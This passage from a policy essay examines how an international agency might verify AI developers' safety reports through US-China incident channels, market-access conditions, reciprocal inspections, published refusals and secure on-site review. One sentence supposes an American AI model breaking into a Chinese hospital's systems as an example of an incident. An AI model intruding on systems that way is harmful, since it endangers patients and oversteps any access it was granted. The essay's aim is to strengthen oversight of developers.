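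China supports the UN as the "main channel" for governing AI (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). But its foreign ministry calls American chip controls "long-arm jurisdiction" (Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*) and would probably describe foreign demands for developers' records the same way. Some Chinese experts are more receptive. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese AI strategy institute, rejected calls for a slowdown but suggested safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation (DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*).

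In November both governments joined Russia in criticising the ICC and arguing that state officials should be immune from its prosecutions, according to *البيت الأبيض: أمريكا وروسيا والصين ملتزمون بالأمن الدولي* in the Saudi newspaper Okaz. That is a bad sign for an agency that would need both governments to accept an outside body's findings.

The EU already examines foreign developers, because the AI Act covers any provider that places a model on the EU market. The EU has given up little by doing this, since it hosts few leading developers.

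### The US-China dialogue

Asia Society notes that China listed AI talks among the results of a presidential summit in Beijing in May 2026, although Washington at first issued no matching statement. The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News gave 27 November as the date of the next session in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Neither government appears to have announced results from that session by early December.

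The main result so far is the planned incident channel. EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that, in mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after a warning. The Russian state agency Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Bessent also expects the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

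When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. An inspector would therefore have no text to check conduct against. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

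Even with a working incident channel, each government would control what the other hears. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that the United States and China would have to get reports from their own companies and agree on a threshold for telling each other (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room*). If an American model broke into a Chinese hospital's systems, Washington would have to decide whether to admit it. Chris McGuire, a former US official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that current relations allow. The think tank IFP recommends using the dialogue to prepare verification measures, which would go well beyond exchanging warnings.

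### Market access in exchange for honest reports

Other countries could refuse to let a developer sell its models unless it filed truthful reports and admitted the agency's auditors. Members of the 1987 Montreal Protocol similarly restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members, which made staying out expensive.

Suppose the developer in the running example makes $2.4 billion a year in profit in the countries that impose the condition. Its home state lets half of the penalties through, so the expected penalty is $75 million, and the other countries need to add $125 million to it. Since the agency exposes a false report only one time in eight, those countries would have to take away more than $1 billion each time it exposes one, or just over five months of the developer's profit there.

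A refused audit is easier to punish than a false report because everyone can see it. If the lottery picks a developer's false report, admitting the auditors costs the developer an average of $300 million, even with its home state's help. Exclusion for refusing must therefore cost it more than $300 million, which is about six and a half weeks' profit. If the exclusion is shorter than that, a dishonest developer would rather refuse the audit.

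The condition should apply to all of a company's products. Otherwise a developer could keep its riskiest model for internal use and continue to sell the others. Even then, exclusion can't stop people from downloading a model that its developer has published.

If six of the eight developers have the same home state, excluding them would leave hospitals and businesses elsewhere with only two suppliers. Governments would hesitate to do this, and if they carried out the threat only half the time, the exclusion would have to last twice as long to deter developers equally well. The home state might also impose tariffs in return. A large group of countries could bear these losses more easily than the EU alone, but each would be tempted to keep buying the models while the others enforced the exclusion.

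The United States has its own leverage over Chinese developers. HK01 cites an IFP estimate that American chips will provide about 65% of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, nearly half of it rented abroad. Washington could offer access to chips in return for honest reports. But it restricted those rentals in November 2026 to preserve its technological lead, and it can use access to reward honesty only if it is willing to relax the restriction.

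### The same report in several countries

A developer could also file identical reports with several governments, so that no single state could suppress the report. If three states each allow a penalty half the time, independently, the chance that at least one does is 87.5%, which raises the expected penalty from $75 million to about $131 million. The governments could compare cryptographic fingerprints of their reports to check that they had all received the same one.

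However, extra copies of a false report do not make it more accurate, so the agency would still need audits. The states' decisions may not be independent, because a powerful home state could put pressure on all of them at once. The home state could also forbid its developers to file abroad. Each extra copy also gives spies another place to steal the report from.

### Inspecting each other

Under reciprocal inspection, each state accepts inspectors in return for the right to send its own. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 let Soviet inspectors watch the gates of a missile plant in Utah while American inspectors watched those of a plant at Votkinsk in Russia. The inspections continued for 13 years.

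Gan finds that such an agreement can last only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. In the paper's illustrative example of a pause in AI development, the agreement can last about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, and doubling the cost rules out cooperation from the start. Monitoring also becomes more expensive as rivals become more equal. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but remained six months behind, deterrence would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

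These costs include resources but not the secrets that inspectors might learn. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. Reciprocal inspections would also be unequal, since a state with six leading developers would expose all six to its rival and see only two of the rival's in return. Both governments might prefer lenient inspections because each has companies to protect.

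### Published refusals

The agency could publish every refusal and the stated reason, as ICAO threatened to do with states that withheld their audit results. Publication costs little and gives other countries a record to act on, but they learn less from each refusal when a state refuses often.

Suppose one report in ten is false, and the home state blocks every audit of a false report. If it also blocks 20% of audits of truthful reports to protect genuine secrets, a blocked report has a 36% chance of being false. If it blocks 60% of them, the chance falls to 16%. A government can therefore make a lie harder to detect by also refusing many audits of truthful reports. The agency could limit this by allowing each state only a few refusals a year, though a state with six developers would ask for more than a state with one.

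### Legitimate secrets

Some secrecy protects the public, because details from a safety report could help someone misuse or steal a model. Governments also have reason to suspect inspectors. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used a UN weapons inspection team in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government.

An auditor can often do without the most sensitive material. To check whether a developer left out four of its five test runs, the auditor needs the number of runs and their scores, but not the model's answers about viruses. If the answers matter, the auditor could read them on the developer's premises, on computers with no outside connection, and leave with only a conclusion. The PCAOB accepted a similar arrangement in China, where its inspectors could read some personal information but not take it away. Shih and colleagues also discuss joint research on verification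 tools, which could make both governments more willing to trust the computers used for these inspections.

Secure review still leaves the home state with considerable control. It can reject inspectors, as Iran did, or take months to give them security clearance. It also controls the building, so inspectors would need to check the records against fingerprints the developer had already sent to the agency to confirm that the records were the originals. Other countries would then have to trust a verdict without seeing the evidence.

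Military work is the hardest to handle. No major power is likely to let a body with foreign members inspect the AI systems it uses in war, so a treaty would probably exempt them. A developer could then move a risky project into a defence contract, and the home state could truthfully say that the project's records were classified. The agency might require the state to have its own auditors with security clearance examine the project and certify the result, but the agency would then be relying on a government that had reason to protect the developer.
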